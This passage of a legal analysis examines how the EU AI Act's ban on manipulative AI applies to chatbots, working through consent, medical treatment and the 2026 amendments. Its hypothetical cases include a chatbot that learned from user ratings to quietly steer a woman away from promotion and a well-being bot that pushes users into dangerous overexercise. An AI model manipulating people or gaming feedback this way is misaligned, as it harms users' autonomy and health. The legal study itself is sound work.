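Under the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the word "purposefully" covers systems that learned to manipulate in training, for instance by gaming human feedback, even if nobody intended it. Joan's chatbot learned from ratings to pass over talk of advancement, so it probably meets the first condition. The Commission excludes "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions, but it doesn't explain how to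 tell incidental manipulation from learned manipulation. The test that Farquhar and colleagues use would help. By that test, the change in Joan's priorities is hard to call incidental, because the chatbot had an incentive to cause it and did.

Impairment is harder to show. According to the Commission, making an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and the effects the AI system may have on one's own behavior. Suppose Joan turns down a promotion in the sixth month. She knows the salary and the hours, but not that the chatbot has influenced her. An authority would have to show that not knowing this substantially reduced her ability to make an informed decision, and that she would otherwise have taken the job. It would normally consider the effect on an average member of the group the system targets, but it can consider the effect on a particular person when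 the influence is highly personalized.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Lasting or irreversible damage usually counts, but bruises and passing discomfort usually don't. The European Commission looks for "objective and observable effects", so Joan's gladness would not settle whether the chatbot had harmed her. The harm condition resembles an uninfluenced evaluator here, because changing someone's preferences can't change whether she has had a heart attack or lost her savings. The condition works less well for a missed promotion, because whether shorter hours for less pay are a harm depends partly on Joan's values, which the chatbot changed.

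### Treatment with explicit consent

Under Recital 29, the ban should not affect medical treatment, such as the psychological treatment of a mental illness, if it follows the applicable law and medical standards. The recital gives "explicit consent of the individuals or their legal representatives" as an example of those standards. A recital guides the interpretation of an EU law but does not itself set a rule.

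The recital mentions consent, not a request, so the exception can cover a patient who merely agreed to what a therapist or chatbot proposed. But the treatment must also meet medical standards, so a chatbot that offered to change a client's sexual orientation would probably not qualify even with his explicit consent.

The European Commission's guidelines make explicit consent a condition for using subliminal techniques in treatment, while the recital mentions it only as an example of what proper treatment involves. This difference could matter to Marieke during a manic episode, when a court can order treatment that she refuses. A hospital that used a manipulative chatbot in her treatment could argue from the recital that lawful compulsory care doesn't need her consent at the time. Under the Commission's wording, the hospital would need consent from her or her representative, and it is unclear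 whether her self-binding directive would be enough.

The exception is also limited to medical treatment. Ruth was not ill when she hired a coach, so the exception would not cover an AI coach that did the same work. It could cover a chatbot that treated Daniel's panic attacks, but neither the recital nor the guidelines make clear whether his consent to treatment for panic would extend to a change in what he thinks he owes his parents.

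### Agreeing to influence one won't notice

An AI coach for Ruth could still be legal if it used only what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. Such a system is open about its aims and how it works, gives accurate information and leaves the person able to weigh it. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense.

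Consent can help to distinguish invited influence from imposed influence. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster. The system does not count as manipulative if it is open about these techniques and users make a free and informed choice to use it. Users don't have to notice each cue, because they have agreed in advance to influence they won't perceive, as Mele's smoker does when she books a hypnotist.

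Openness matters because people can consent only to what they know about. In the Commission's view, people are not choosing freely if they are unaware of the techniques "or their impact". An app could tell Ruth that it uses hidden cues and still fail to inform her if it didn't explain how they tend to affect people's ambitions. For many systems, nobody has measured those effects. The people on Reddit's Change My View had asked for persuasion, but they could not have given informed consent to bots they took for humans.

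The Commission doesn't discuss requests that a system has induced. If Joan's chatbot used manipulative remarks to make her plead for help, her plea was itself a decision she would not otherwise have made. An authority could reasonably treat the plea as part of the distortion instead of as consent to it. The authority would still have to show that significant harm was likely to follow.

### A coach that people wanted

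In another of the European Commission's examples, a provider offers a well-being chatbot that gives users tailored advice on physical and psychological exercises to support a healthy lifestyle. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively, without resting or drinking water. Some users can reasonably be expected to follow this advice, exercise in a way they otherwise would not have, and have a heart attack or another serious health problem. The Commission concludes that the ban applies even if the provider intended none of this. It is enough that the chatbot can distort some users' behavior in such a harmful way and that the provider has not taken suitable precautions.

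These users presumably chose the app because they wanted coaching, but that plays no part in the Commission's reasoning. One possible explanation is that people who ask for help getting fit have not asked to be driven to collapse. But the article also contains no exception for a user who tells the chatbot to push him as hard as it can and ignore his complaints.

His request could still help the provider indirectly. If Tomas understood the risk to his heart and how the chatbot would work on him, an authority would struggle to show that the chatbot had impaired his ability to make an informed decision. But if he had only asked to be pushed hard, his request would show little about what he understood. He also can't consent for other people. If the chatbot persuaded him to drive home exhausted and he hit a pedestrian, her injuries would count as harm whatever he had agreed to.

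Consent may help a provider even less when a system exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Article 5(1)(b) bans this if it distorts their behavior and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, but authorities don't have to prove that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission reasons that children and other vulnerable people are already less able to make informed decisions. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under this second ban because anyone can experience it, though exploiting it may still violate the first ban.

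Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) interprets the guidelines as requiring an intention to cause significant harm. But under Recital 29, such an intention is expressly not required, and the provider of the well-being chatbot had none. Still, Privacy World is probably right that the ban can permit hidden manipulation that isn't harmful.

### Harmless influence that nobody asked for

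The European Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. Quitting may be stressful and uncomfortable, but the Commission considers these effects temporary and outweighed by the health benefits. It therefore places the chatbot outside the ban, without asking whether users agreed to subliminal techniques or wanted to quit. It also excludes security training that imitates phishing attacks and exploits people's biases without their knowledge.

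A system could secretly turn a contented smoker into a contented non-smoker without breaking Article 5(1)(a), because the smoker is unlikely to suffer significant harm. This would still be manipulation by the Commission's account of consent. The article therefore does not generally require an invitation to influence people, just as an invitation was not a complete defense for the well-being chatbot. Other laws may still apply, such as EU consumer law, which restricts misleading and aggressive business practices without requiring significant harm.

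### Weaknesses of the ban

The Commission says that the ban protects people's autonomy as well as their well-being, and should prevent AI systems from reducing them to mere tools. The harm condition fits the aim of protecting well-being better than the aim of protecting autonomy. Joan's chatbot used her to get better ratings, whether or not she lost anything. A defender of the condition could reply that without it, the ban would cover much trivial influence. They could add that breaking the ban carries the act's highest fines, which is one of the Commission's reasons for interpreting the ban narrowly. These are good arguments for punishing harmless manipulation less severely, but weaker ones for leaving it out of the act.

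The focus on behavior leaves a larger gap. The Commission mentions the formation of values and opinions when it describes subliminal techniques, but the ban applies only if the influence leads to a harmful decision. A person whose values have changed may also make competent decisions by her new values. Suppose Joan learned everything the chatbot had done and still turned down the promotion. Her decision would be informed in every respect the Commission lists, even though she made it by the standard the chatbot gave her. She would pass a test of whether she can make an informed decision because it measures how well she pursues what she wants and doesn't examine how she came to want it.

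Even impaired decision-making can be hard to prove. An authority doesn't have to wait for harm, but it needs evidence of how the system is likely to change people's behavior. The European Commission concedes that psychological harm is difficult to measure and may not be apparent at first. The Commission also excludes harm from outside causes that the provider could not reasonably foresee, and other troubles may have contributed to a user's depression.

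Looking at average users could also miss influence aimed at only a few, like the harmful encouragement in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. An authority that suspected such influence could examine the effect on particular people, but would have to find them first.

### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 27, left the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) unchanged but added a separate ban in which consent is decisive. The new ban took effect on December 2, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Providers break it only if their system is meant to generate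 such material or lacks adequate safeguards, but nobody has to prove significant harm. Lawmakers could have given consent a similar role in the ban on manipulation, although people can say exactly which picture they agree to much more easily than they can describe a future change in their values.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which cover manipulation, still seem to be current. The adopted version dates from July 29, 2025. Latvia's central bank still refers companies to them in its *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, but notes that they don't cover the new ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent. The Commission is consulting on separate guidelines for that ban until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella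 bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

Since August 2, 2026, companies have also had to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. This removes one kind of deception, but a chatbot labeled as AI can still break the ban, because the European Commission accepts that deceptive techniques can sometimes distort behavior despite the label.

The amendments also changed who enforces the ban. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office now has sole authority over AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can demand information and inspect companies, which could help it get evidence that outsiders can't. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026.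 Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring, after AI agents had gained access to outside organizations. No enforcement case under Article 5(1)(a) appears to be public yet.

Consumer law may soon cover some manipulation that the AI Act does not. The Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would forbid traders to design or run online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whether or not this causes significant harm. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise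 of Consumer Protection*, point out that it would also treat continuing to use a service as a consumer's decision. If Joan's chatbot manipulated her into using it for longer, its developer might therefore break the new law even if she lost nothing else. It is less clear that the law would protect her ambitions, because the proposal is mainly about what people do as consumers.
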